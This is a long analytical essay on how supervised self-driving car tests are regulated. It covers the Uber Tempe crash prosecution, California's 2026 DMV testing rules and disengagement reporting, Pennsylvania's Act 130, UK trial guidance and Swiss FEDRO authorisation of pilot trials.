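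In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) announced that she had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Jones Day notes that she gave no further reasons. She may have thought that Uber's conduct was not criminal, or that a prosecutor could not prove it was. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture.

Polk recommended that the police investigate the operator, Vasquez, further (Fortune, 2019). She also doubted that the video showed the collision accurately, according to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year's self-driving car death*. The road looks darker in the video than it was, so a jury in a case against Vasquez might conclude from it that even an attentive driver could not have seen Herzberg in time.

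Maricopa County prosecutors then took the case back. Their conflict of interest had concerned Uber, which no longer faced charges, but part of Vasquez's defence would be that Uber was to blame. On 15 September 2020, two and a half years after the crash, they charged her with negligent homicide.

In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence. The prosecution has to show that the defendant failed to recognise a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that this failure was a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have done. An ordinary lapse of attention is not enough. The streaming was therefore important evidence, because it suggested that Vasquez had chosen not to watch the road.

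Her lawyers disputed that she was watching the programme. According to Newsday (2023), they said it was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee. Her gaze direction does not easily rule this out, since the driver's right knee is close to the centre console in an American car. But their account fits poorly with the cabin video of her putting a phone in the console, and with her earlier statement that she was using the car's tablet.

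The defence's version would have made her less culpable, particularly if Uber expected operators to read messages while driving, though it is unclear whether it did. Even in that version, she was looking at a phone when her job was to watch the road.

The lawyers also blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee. Albert Jaynes Morrison, one of her lawyers, told the judge that a crash was "not a question of if but when". The NTSB's findings support his criticism of the company, but they do not show that every operator working alone would have looked away for five of the last six seconds before the crash.

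On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023) summarises an official statement in which the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, called the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

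Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is in one respect more serious than negligence, because it requires knowing about a risk and disregarding it. But endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so the plea avoided the hardest question for a trial, whether Herzberg would have lived if Vasquez had been watching.

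She was convicted of an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. A three-year probation term starting at sentencing would have ended in July 2026, but it is unclear whether the court has reclassified the conviction.

### What the plea settled

Vasquez's plea settled her criminal case, but it did not require a court to compare her responsibility with Uber's. Gizmodo therefore overstated the plea's effect when it wrote that it ended a long debate over who should be held responsible and that the answer was the human.

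It also created no binding precedent. In US law, binding precedent comes from appeal court rulings on how the law applies to a set of facts. Vasquez's case ended in a trial court, without a trial or an appeal. The case therefore produced no appeal ruling on how much attention a test operator owes the public, whether evidence of automation complacency can be a defence, or when an employer's failures are serious enough to excuse the operator.

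The decision not to charge Uber was one prosecutor's judgment of the evidence in one case. It was not an acquittal and set no precedent, so prosecutors can still charge another company after another crash. A civil court might have examined Uber's conduct, but the company settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports the NTSB's criticism of Uber's development decisions, but the NTSB has no power to punish a company.

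The case shows that prosecutors may charge a test operator even though software was driving. They have also charged private drivers. Newsday reports that in 2022 prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light in California and killed two people. A company's lawyers would be wise to tell operators about this risk before they take the job.

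It is much less clear what would happen to an operator who watches the road and still misses a hazard. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. That is not reasonable, but Vasquez would have had a few seconds to respond if she had been watching the road. The question is more relevant to a car that swerves without warning.

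### Who should bear the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest an automated system often takes the blame for failures they could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology. People come to see the operator as the faulty part of a sound machine, and they give less attention to the designers and managers who shaped the operator's job.

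Her first example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. Misleading instruments led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error, although the control room was badly designed and managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters.

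Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover. American news outlets emphasised the pilots' confusion, but the manufacturer already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Automation had also left the pilots with less practice flying by hand. US regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish objects that responsibility has stayed with pilots while much of the control has moved to computers.

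Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. She expects operators to be most exposed to blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone understands the system's part in it.

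Within days of the crash in Tempe, the police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the operator, Vasquez. Haste may explain that early reaction, but it cannot explain the later prosecution, because the NTSB had described Uber's failures at length by the time prosecutors charged Vasquez.

Her position also differed from that of the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their job with misleading instruments. Vasquez could see the road, had a working brake and knew that Uber prohibited phone use. She had no control over the software, the disabled emergency braking or the decision to send her out alone, but she could choose whether to play a television programme.

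In reply, the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had also asked her to log events, but she was not doing that when she looked down. A person paid to supervise a dangerous machine breaches a clear duty by streaming a video, even if the employer has made the supervision dull and difficult.

A defender of Elish's view could answer that such breaches are predictable. Employees in Google's early trial knew that cameras were recording them, yet each was clearly inattentive at some point. Some used their devices extensively and some fell asleep. A company that knows this and still relies on one unwatched operator is accepting a risk on the public's behalf.

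That is a strong argument for holding Uber responsible but a weaker one for excusing Vasquez, the operator. A court does not have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them, so the guilt of one does not reduce the guilt of the other. The Tempe case remains troubling because the only party criminally charged had the least power to change how the tests were run.

Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal theories of liability. Her argument would be more persuasive in a prosecution over the kind of sudden sideways movement that Avride reported to NHTSA. An operator who was watching the road with both hands on the wheel would have done what the industry's rules require. Charging that person would punish them for a failure that only the company could have prevented.

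## State testing permits in California and Pennsylvania

No court examined how Uber supervised Rafaela Vasquez before the Tempe crash. A state that issues testing permits can review a company's supervision before the first drive, and can stop a test without proving a crime. Arizona did not require Uber to apply before testing, but California requires an application from every company that tests on its roads. Pennsylvania replaced its voluntary guidance with a legal requirement after the crash.

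### The rules California adopted in 2026

In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed to rewrite its testing rules. It revised the text in December 2025 and again in January 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, although some duties began later. In a background paper for a June hearing, the California State Assembly (2026) called them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in April 2018.

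| Provision | In force from |
|---|---|
| Safety cases, crash reports in the federal format, targeted restrictions on permits | 28 April 2026 |
| Police notices for traffic violations by automated vehicles | 1 July 2026 |
| Monthly reports on mileage, system failures and hard braking | 26 August 2026 |

The dates for crash and monthly reports come from California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to permit holders.

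Companies won several changes between the proposal and the final text. The DMV had planned to require a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but it dropped this requirement after companies complained that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. It also agreed to accept a description of the safety case instead of all the evidence behind it. In December, the DMV removed the annual disengagement reports, the largest change for supervised tests, as Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported.

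### Applying for a permit

Before applying for a California testing permit, a company must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable, each operational design domain (ODD) in which it plans to drive. The company itself then decides whether public-road testing is safe. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the full text of the rules, requires only that the company has "reasonably determined" that it is safe.

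A company applying for a California testing permit must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. It must also list each vehicle and the version of its driving software, as well as each test driver (the DMV's term for a test operator in the driver's seat). The application costs $3,600 for up to 10 vehicles and 20 drivers, plus $50 for each additional batch of up to that size. A company with 41 cars and 71 drivers would pay about $3,800 for a two-year permit, enough to hire an outside expert only briefly.

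The most demanding document is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The company must describe how it will use the system, how the main parts work together, how it tested them and how it manages safety risks. The section on risk management must include real incidents the company detected and how it responded. These examples are useful because they are harder to fake than a written policy, which a company could copy from a consultant.

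A company that tests with an operator does not have to describe its operational design domain (ODD), remote operations or plan for emergency services, which the rules require only for driverless tests and commercial deployment. Unless the DMV asks elsewhere in the application, it may not learn how fast the cars will travel or on what kinds of road, although speeds and sight lines largely determine how long an operator has to react.

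California's definition of a safety case is also poorly suited to supervised tests. It requires an argument that the automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk, but an unfinished prototype may well pose such a risk on its own, which is why it has an operator. Koopman and Osyk treat the prototype and its operator as one system, so under their approach the company would have to show that the operator can catch the failures that remain. A company could make that argument in its safety case, but none of the required elements includes it.

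The DMV has ten business days to say whether the application is complete. It then reviews the contents and may consult outside experts, who must protect company secrets. It can refuse a permit if it finds that the tests would pose an unreasonable risk, but the rules do not specify how good the supervision has to be.

### Who may supervise the car

California requires the operator in a supervised test to be in the driver's seat, which it defines as any sitting or standing position in the vehicle from which a person can drive it. The monitors in the passenger seats of Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin would not have met this requirement. To test that way in California, a company would need a driverless permit, which requires it to first complete at least 50,000 automated miles with a test driver. A standing shuttle attendant can meet the driver's seat requirement, but probably not if the controller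 is in a closed compartment, as it was on a shuttle in Las Vegas.

Test drivers must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. They must not have been convicted of driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must enrol them in the Employer Pull Notice Program, through which the DMV tells employers about changes in their drivers' records. It must also remove from testing any driver who stops meeting these conditions.

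The California DMV describes a test driver's duty to monitor in two places, with different wording. In its definition of a test driver, it expects the person to watch the surroundings, supervise both the vehicle and the automated driving system, and be able to take over immediately. The DMV added this detail in 2026 to clarify the job. Under a separate list of requirements, the driver must have situational awareness "or" be actively monitoring and able to take over. A company could read that "or" as a choice, although the definition leaves little room for that.

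Training must cover the system's capabilities and limits, and include instruction behind the wheel from an experienced driver and practice in recovering from dangerous situations. It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system, which is sensible because the job changes so much as the software improves. The rules set no minimum hours and require no test. They also don't require a company to stage faults in its own system, although this exercise is the most likely to show whether a driver notices them.

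California's regulations treat fatigue and drug and alcohol use inconsistently across the people they cover. Test drivers of heavy trucks must keep to limits on working hours and join a drug and alcohol testing programme, but test drivers of cars do not have to do either. A company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue. It does not have to do this for the person on board, whose only task for hours may be watching a car drive itself.

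### Oversight during the test

After a crash in California, the company must send the DMV the same report that it must send NHTSA, including any text it withholds from the public. In a case like Tesla's, California officials would therefore have known at once that a remote operator was driving. The state adopted NHTSA's June 2025 reporting rules, which raised the threshold for reporting, so companies might not report minor contacts to either agency. Companies would still have to report crashes to the DMV if NHTSA withdrew its order.

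The DMV can also request sensor data and video from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the sensor data for three years. The examples in the rules cover what the vehicle detected and commanded, but not cabin video, which in Tempe showed why the operator had not reacted. The DMV could still request cabin video because the list of examples is not exhaustive, but the rules do not require companies to record it.

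Holders of a supervised permit must apply to add vehicles or drivers, or to change the training programme. Holders of a driverless permit must also submit a new application before testing in a new area, on a new type of road or at speeds more than 15 mph higher. Supervised permits do not require one for these changes, so a company could apparently run its own controlled tests and then move from 25 mph streets to 45 mph roads without the DMV first checking whether its operators would still have time to react.

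The California DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a testing permit. It normally gives 15 days' notice but can act at once against an imminent hazard. The company may demand a hearing, and it must explain how it has fixed the problem before it resumes testing. Restrictions, which are new in 2026, can reduce the size of a fleet, limit its hours or area, or require support staff in the vehicle. After a series of missed failures, for example, the DMV could require a second person in the test car instead of having to choose between issuing a warning and stopping all testing.

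### Why Pony.ai lost its permit

In May 2022 the California DMV revoked the testing permit of Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, because the company had failed to monitor its safety drivers' records (UPI, 2022). The DMV checked those records when Pony.ai applied to renew the permit and found what a spokesperson called "numerous violations". The permit covered 41 vehicles and 71 safety drivers, according to Automotive Fleet's *Pony.ai Loses Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles with Driver*.

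Pony.ai said the DMV had objected to the records of three drivers, about 4% of the total. Both accounts can be true if each of the three had several violations. The company also pointed out that nobody had been injured in its 6.8 million test miles since 2017, according to TechNode's *California revokes Pony.ai permit in blow to company's self-driving aspirations* (2022). That is a better safety record than many companies could show, but it does not address the complaint. The company had not been checking whether its drivers still met the state's conditions for supervising a test car.

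The DMV had already suspended Pony.ai's driverless permit in November 2021, after one of its cars crashed in Fremont without hitting another vehicle. According to South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai’s driverless testing permit after solo collision*, that suspension did not affect the company's supervised tests. The revocation in May ended those too. This was a severe penalty for a lapse that Pony.ai traced to three people. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV might have imposed a restriction instead.

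The case shows that California is willing to stop a test over poor management of operators before anyone is hurt. The violations were unusually easy to find because the DMV keeps driving records itself and did not need the company's cooperation. Even so, it reportedly found them only during a renewal, so ineligible drivers could have been supervising cars for months.

A driving record is only a rough guide to how someone will supervise automation. It may show that a person speeds or drives drunk, which is a reasonable ground for exclusion, but it is much less useful for predicting who will look at a phone after 70 uneventful laps. Nothing in the accounts of the Pony.ai case suggests that the DMV examined how attentively the company's drivers worked, how long their shifts were or whether anybody reviewed video of them.

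### What disengagement rates measured

Until 2026, California's best-known data on supervised tests were its annual disengagement reports. The former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases in which the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take over. Journalists and companies often ranked developers by disengagements per mile.

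Comparing companies' safety by their disengagement rates was a mistake, because the companies drove on different roads, tested different kinds of system and had different ideas of when a driver should step in. In 2014 and 2015, Mercedes-Benz reported several hundred times as many disengagements per mile as Google, but its system was not plausibly several hundred times as dangerous.

The rate also mixes failures with caution. Let *F* be the rate of dangerous failures and *m* the share of them that the operator misses, as before, and let *P* be the rate of takeovers in which the system would have coped by itself. The reported rate is then roughly

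*R* = *F*(1 − *m*) + *P*

A company can lower *R* by improving its software, which reduces *F*. But *R* also falls if operators miss more failures, or if they reduce *P* by waiting longer before taking over. Neither change makes the test safer, and waiting longer may make it more dangerous.

The illustrative stages used earlier for a maturing prototype show how misleading disengagement rates can be. At the second stage, the system fails dangerously once per 10,000 miles and the operator misses 10% of failures. Ignoring precautionary takeovers, the company would report about one disengagement per 11,000 miles. At the third stage, the system fails once per 20,000 miles and the operator misses 40% of failures, so the company would report about one disengagement per 33,000 miles. The reported rate falls by two-thirds, while the rate of unmitigated failures doubles.

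A company that wants to look good therefore has a reason to tell its operators to hold back from taking control. Uber and some Chinese companies did tell operators this, but they may have done so to learn more from each error, and it is unclear whether any company did it to look good. This is still a bad incentive to build into a public report, especially since a company that wanted to test without a driver had to show the DMV how its supervised tests had gone.

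The California DMV said it dropped the disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wrote that the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, even a routine one. That overstates what the rule covered, although companies may have reported more than they had to. Companies had also lobbied against the reports and collectively opposed any expansion of them. Their criticism was largely right, though they also had an interest in ending a ranking that embarrassed some of them.

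The change matters because it covers so much testing. Permit holders in California drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test*.

### The measures that replaced them

Companies now report each time a test driver takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", the DMV's term for a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. These monthly reports give the time, place and cause in plain language. A separate report gives the mileage.

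The new rule tries to remove *P* from the formula. A precautionary takeover should no longer make the company look worse, so operators should have less incentive to hold back. The rule also stops companies from leaving out a failure because a simulation suggests nothing would have happened. Simulated replays like Google's in 2015 are valuable, but a company that could use them to decide what to report would benefit from optimistic simulations.

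Removing *P* gives companies a different kind of discretion, because they make the first decision about whether a takeover was precautionary. Suppose an operator sees a test car drift towards a van and steers back at once. The takeover was unnecessary if the software was about to correct itself, but it was a response to a failure if the software had misjudged the gap, as Avride's did. The DMV would have to request the data to check the company's decision.

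The new reports also still depend on *m*. If the operator misses a failure and the vehicle hits nobody, the failure does not appear in any report. In the example above, the reported rate would fall by two-thirds under the new rule, as it did under the old one.

Hard-braking reports depend less on the operator's judgement. Companies must report when the automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Frequent hard braking can mean that a system notices hazards late, but a system that fails to brake produces no report. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe would have reduced the number of events the company had to report. An operator who brakes early also prevents a reportable event, so this measure does not penalise caution.

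From July 2026, police can also issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law. The notices give the DMV evidence that did not come from the company and can cover mistakes that an operator missed, but only if an officer sees the violation.

### Pennsylvania after the Tempe crash

Several companies, including Uber, were already testing in Pittsburgh in March 2018. Pennsylvania had no permit law like California's. In July 2018, after the crash, its transport department issued guidance asking companies to notify it of their tests and explain their safety precautions. The department had little legal power to enforce this guidance and relied on companies to cooperate, which they had good reason to do because few wanted to be seen refusing after a pedestrian had died. Uber obtained the department's authorisation before it returned to Pittsburgh's roads that December.

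A voluntary system works best with companies that expect scrutiny, and offers less protection against a small developer that is short of money and has no public reputation to lose. Pennsylvania's legislature replaced the voluntary system in November 2022 with Act 130, which took effect the following July. Companies now need a certificate of compliance from the department to test or deploy highly automated vehicles, with or without a person on board. They must also carry at least $1 million of insurance, a fifth of what California requires.

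The certificate of compliance gave the department's role a legal basis, but it does not necessarily lead officials to examine supervision more closely. It appears to rest largely on the company's own statements that it meets the conditions in the act. Under the 2018 guidance, reviewers could ask how a company would keep its operators attentive, though they could not insist on a good answer. It is unclear how far the department still asks about this.

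### What officials can check for themselves

California reviews much more than Pennsylvania's certificate seems to require, but it also depends on companies for most of what it knows about supervision.

| Condition in California | How the DMV knows |
|---|---|
| Drivers' records are clean | Its own records, for drivers licensed in California |
| Drivers completed their training | The company certifies it and supplies a course outline |
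| Drivers are competent | The company certifies it |
| Controlled tests showed that road tests would be safe | The company decides |
| The company manages safety risks | The company describes how, and the DMV reviews the description |
| Drivers pay attention on the road | No routine report |

Relying on a company's statements has some value. A false certification gives the DMV grounds to revoke a permit, and writing a safety case may lead managers to notice a problem. But someone at the company has to know the facts. Uber's managers in Tempe could have honestly stated that they spot-checked cabin video, even if they didn't know how rarely it happened.

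California's current rules would have exposed some of Uber's other weaknesses. The company had no formal safety plan and no safety department, so it would have struggled to describe its safety management. Companies can use the section on vehicle integration to explain how their changes affect the original car's safety features. Uber might have disclosed there that it had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and a reviewer might have asked what would replace it.

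The rules would have done less about the operator's working conditions. Vasquez had completed Uber's training course, but Uber could still have sent her out alone, on a shift of up to ten hours, with a camera whose recordings nobody watched. The DMV could have asked about these arrangements when it reviewed the application, but no rule would have prompted it to. Once the tests had begun, the DMV would mostly have had to wait for an incident before it could formally request information.

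## Trial approval in the United Kingdom and Switzerland

The California DMV reviews a company's safety case before it issues a testing permit. The British government also expects companies to write a safety case, but they can start testing without anyone's approval. Switzerland authorises each trial individually.

### Law and guidance in the UK

UK law requires a test vehicle to be roadworthy and insured, and to have a driver or operator who is ready and able to take control. The government sets out its other expectations in the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), which is mostly guidance.

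| Subject | Law | Guidance in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A driver or operator able to take control at all times | Consider a second person |
| Experience | A licence for the type of vehicle | Several years' driving, and practice on closed roads |
| Screens | No viewing of anything unrelated to the journey | Clear company rules on behaviour |
| Safety case | No requirement | A detailed case and a shorter public version |
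| Data recorder | No requirement | A recorder that shows who or what was in control |

A company does not break the law by ignoring the guidance, but a court may take that into account after a crash. Following the guidance does not guarantee immunity.

Companies need official permission only for unusual vehicles. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* (2026), a vehicle that does not meet national rules on construction or lighting may need a special order. A production car with added sensors, like Uber's in Tempe, might therefore need no approval, even though a much slower shuttle with an unconventional design might need it. NHTSA's control over imported shuttles has the same weakness.

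The Department for Transport revised the code on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to its web page introducing the code, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). Some of the 2023 guidance on safety drivers may therefore have changed, although a revised code cannot change the law.

### Safety drivers and safety operators

In the code, a safety driver is someone who can control the vehicle's speed and direction. A safety operator does the same job for a vehicle that may have no driver's seat or conventional controls. The operator can be outside the vehicle. Both must have a full view of the road ahead and watch the traffic and the vehicle's systems, so that they can take over even without a prompt from the system.

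The ban on viewing screen content unrelated to driving applies even when the ADS is driving. A test operator who watched a television programme at the wheel of a test car in Britain would therefore commit an offence even if the car hit no one.

The Department for Transport makes the safety driver responsible for the vehicle's safe operation at all times, in manual or automated mode. It also says the organisers are always responsible for a safe trial. These statements are compatible, but the first goes too far if it covers failures no driver could correct, such as the sudden sideways movements of Avride's cars. A company could quote it after a crash caused by such a failure to blame its driver.

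The code lets companies set operators' working hours, but they should have procedures to prevent fatigue and consult the rules for other professional drivers. Companies should also monitor operators' situational awareness and record distraction, particularly before control passes between the system and the person. Focusing on these handovers helps less when a system fails without alerting the operator in time, as Uber's did in Tempe.

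Away from public roads, a safety operator of a vehicle limited to 15 mph needs only an emergency stop. But 15 mph is quite fast among pedestrians. An operator who takes two seconds to respond, in a vehicle that brakes at 0.5 g, needs about 59 feet to stop. A vehicle can also still be in danger after it has stopped, as the shuttle in Las Vegas was.

The 2023 edition allows remote supervision if the company satisfies itself that this is as safe as having a driver inside. Shoosmiths' *Automated vehicles* nevertheless describes ordinary trials as requiring a safety driver in the vehicle. That may be the usual practice, but it is narrower than the 2023 text.

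### What belongs in a trial safety case

A British safety case has to show that "the trial activity can be conducted safely", which the department defines as the absence of unreasonable risk. It should describe the vehicles and where they will drive, give evidence that the trial is safe with the chosen form of supervision, and explain how the company trains its operators and who manages the trial. The British definition suits supervised tests better than California's, which concerns only the risk from the automated system. A British company can admit that its prototype is unsafe by itself and argue that the operator's supervision makes the trial safe.

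For the details, the department refers companies to PAS 1881, a specification from BSI, the British standards body. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* applies to trials in which someone inside the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately. It covers assurance of the controls that person uses to override the system, whether in an emergency or as a precaution. A company can then count the operator as a safeguard only if the controls work when needed. The Las Vegas shuttle, whose hand-held controller was in a closed compartment, would have had difficulty passing such a check. BSI covers the selection and training of operators in a separate document, PAS 1884.

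It is less clear how far a company has to reduce the risk. *Trialling organisation guidance*, from the transport research company TRL, describes the aim as making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which can be more demanding than avoiding unreasonable risk. For example, a company that could put a second person in the car at little cost might argue under the department's definition that the risk with one person is already reasonable. Under TRL's, it would have to explain why it did not add the second person.

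TRL also says that companies need to show local authorities, landowners and insurers that they have a suitable safety case. The department recommends that companies publish an abridged version, and asks them to send any published case to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government's unit for this technology. The department does not ask for the full case, so the unit may know no more about a company's supervision than the public does.

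The abridged version can still be useful. If a company publishes a promise that its operators take a break every two hours, they can tell someone when they don't get one. But the company chooses what to leave out, and may publish the route and insurance arrangements while omitting how often anyone checks the cabin video.

### Records and cooperation with authorities

The department recommends recording data at least ten times a second, and 50 times a second from 30 seconds before an incident to 15 seconds after it. At 45 mph, a car moves 6.6 feet between records at the lower rate and 1.3 feet at the higher one. The data should include braking and steering commands, nearby objects, the operator's interventions, remote commands and network delay. This data would have immediately identified the remote drivers in Tesla's Austin collisions. Because video is optional, the recordings may not show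 why an operator failed to intervene.

Companies should make incident data quickly available to the police, in a form that does not need complex analysis. They should also inform the government's unit before a trial and talk to the police, emergency services and highway authorities. Local authorities that consider a trial unsuitable are "encouraged to consider and propose possible alternatives", but the code gives them no power to refuse it.

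In London, Transport for London (TfL) is the contact for the main roads and can advise companies on using them. A robotaxi company testing there with a safety driver needs no permit for the test, but it must follow the ordinary licensing rules if it carries passengers as a service. The code does not require TfL to assess how the company keeps its drivers attentive.

The department expects companies to tell the police about reportable incidents and recommends regular reports on the trial's progress, which may include incidents. It does not ask for a report on every minor contact. The public can request information that authorities hold, subject to exemptions such as harm to commercial interests, but authorities may have received no report of a minor incident such as a scraped mirror.

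### What the Automated Vehicles Act changes

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles, but most of it is not yet in use. The government was still seeking comments on the safety principles for authorising them in the summer of 2026, according to its *Automated vehicles* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives 9 September as the deadline for responses.

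The UK government planned to bring forward the introduction of permits for automated passenger services to 15 May 2026, to support pilots without a safety driver. Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026) notes that the scheme excludes Northern Ireland. Applicants must be able to take responsibility for the safety and operation of the service.

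Supervised trials stay under the code. *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, the UK government's guidance for emergency services, distinguishes them from the driverless pilots. A London robotaxi company therefore comes under the new scheme when it wants to carry passengers without a safety driver. Arizona and Texas similarly require more of companies once they remove the safety driver. An early prototype with an inattentive safety driver may be more dangerous than a mature system without one, but only the mature system needs a permit.

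### How Switzerland authorises trials

Switzerland requires companies to apply for authorisation even when they have a person on board. The Federal Roads Office (FEDRO) requires it for every public-road trial at Levels 3 to 5, according to its fact sheet for applicants, *Automated driving* (2022). The government proposed in the federal gazette, the Bundesblatt (2021), that FEDRO should be able to authorise trials itself, and FEDRO's *Pilot schemes* states that the office now grants the exemptions. The 2022 fact sheet describes an older procedure in which the federal transport department issued the exemptions, so some conditions may have changed since then.

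The main condition is that the trial produce new findings. FEDRO cannot authorise a trial whose findings the company could obtain without automated vehicles. This protects the public from risks taken merely for publicity. The company must also list every rule it cannot follow and explain how it will compensate for each. The government must consider the remaining risk reasonable and proportionate.

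Someone on board must always be able to override the system and brake by hand, but that person need not sit behind the wheel. Blick's *7 Projekte schweizweit* reports that a safety attendant rides in the passenger seat of a delivery van in Bern that travels at up to 60 km/h. The attendant would have the same difficulty steering as Tesla's passenger-seat monitors.

Applicants submit the attendant's duties and proof of training, a route map that describes difficult spots, and written consent from the road owners. They need at least 100 million Swiss francs of liability cover, far more than the $5 million California requires. FEDRO normally inspects the vehicle together with other authorities. Authorisations are temporary, and companies may have to renew or amend them if conditions change.

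During the trial, the company keeps a logbook of distances, times and incidents, and must be able to show afterwards when the system was driving and whether the attendant took over. FEDRO can demand all the data. *Ist automatisiertes Fahren praxistauglich?*, an article in the trade magazine Bulletin, explains that reliable findings depend on knowing the bad results as well as the good ones. The company must submit a final report within six months of the end of the trial. The fact sheet sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident, though an authorisation could include one.

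These rules apply to all current Swiss shuttle and delivery projects. Scherwey (2026) writes in *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* that these projects all still run as pilots because their vehicles do not yet have type approval under the new rules on automated driving.

### What FEDRO knew about minor events

On 30 November 2026, FEDRO released an overview, under freedom of information law, of events and accidents in pilot trials from March 2025 to November 2026. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, describes four of them. All four vehicles had a safety driver at the wheel.

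| Date in 2026 | Place | Event | Who or what was driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Furttal | Another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind in a queue | Not stated |
| 8 May | Arbon | A bus scraped a wall | Not stated |
| 19 May | Bern | A test vehicle touched a parked vehicle | Remote driver |
| 10 November | Eastern Switzerland | A reversing vehicle touched a moving test vehicle | Safety driver |

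Even a minor incident can come to FEDRO's attention, as the scrape in Arbon shows. According to The Machine Record's *The lidar cooling fins of a self-driving test bus*, part of a roof-level sensor left a small scratch on a building in the narrow old town. Nobody called the police, so the incident would not appear in police records. It still matters because the company hopes to run the service without a driver from mid-2027. Either the system was steering and left too small a margin, or the driver was steering and the sensor may have made the bus wider than he or she realised. The overview does not show which explanation is correct, although the company must be able to establish which mode the bus was in.

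The Machine Record's *A remotely driven LOXO test vehicle touched a parked vehicle* describes a collision similar to Tesla's in Austin. A remote driver was reversing into a parking space while the safety driver sat at the wheel, within reach of the brake. As in Austin, the person on board may have trusted the remote driver too much or had no better view of the gap than the remote driver did. Unlike Tesla's redacted reports, the Swiss overview disclosed that the vehicle was being driven remotely.

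The other two events provide little information about automation. In the Furttal, the test vehicle was standing still, according to The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal*. The collision in November caused an injury, but The Machine Record's *A reversing vehicle touched an AmiGo test vehicle* notes that the overview doesn't identify the injured person or state how severe the injury was. The collision appeared in the overview within 20 days, so FEDRO does not have to wait for a final report to learn about an accident.

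None of the four case descriptions establishes that the automated system was driving. The public could therefore learn almost nothing from the number of cases about how often the systems fail or how often safety drivers miss a failure. The logbooks could provide the distance driven and the companies' data could provide the takeovers, but someone would have to request and analyse both.

The public normally sees much less. FEDRO's *Übersicht über abgeschlossene Pilotversuche Intelligente Mobilität in der Schweiz* (2026) lists completed trials by organisation, place, vehicle type and duration, with a column for remarks but none for incidents. FEDRO also publishes interim and final reports, for which the companies are responsible, according to its *Findings from pilot trials with automated vehicles*. These reports may describe incidents, but often too late to help a passenger decide whether to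 ride. A shuttle trial in Neuhausen ran for two years from February 2018. With six months allowed for the final report, an incident in the first week could have gone unpublished for two and a half years unless an interim report mentioned it.

The delay matters because the Furttal service was due to open to passengers on 28 September (Frank, 2026, *Hier kannst du ab Montag selbstfahrende Autos nutzen*), two months before FEDRO released the overview. Singapore's transport regulator now publishes minor incidents every quarter without waiting for a request, according to CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report* (2026).

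### Can a developer argue for its own safety?

Both countries rely on the company to explain why its trial is safe. The company wants the trial to go ahead, and it chooses which risks to discuss and which evidence to present, so its explanation can mislead even if it contains no lies. For example, managers who trust their operators may describe the training at length but never measure how many failures those operators miss.

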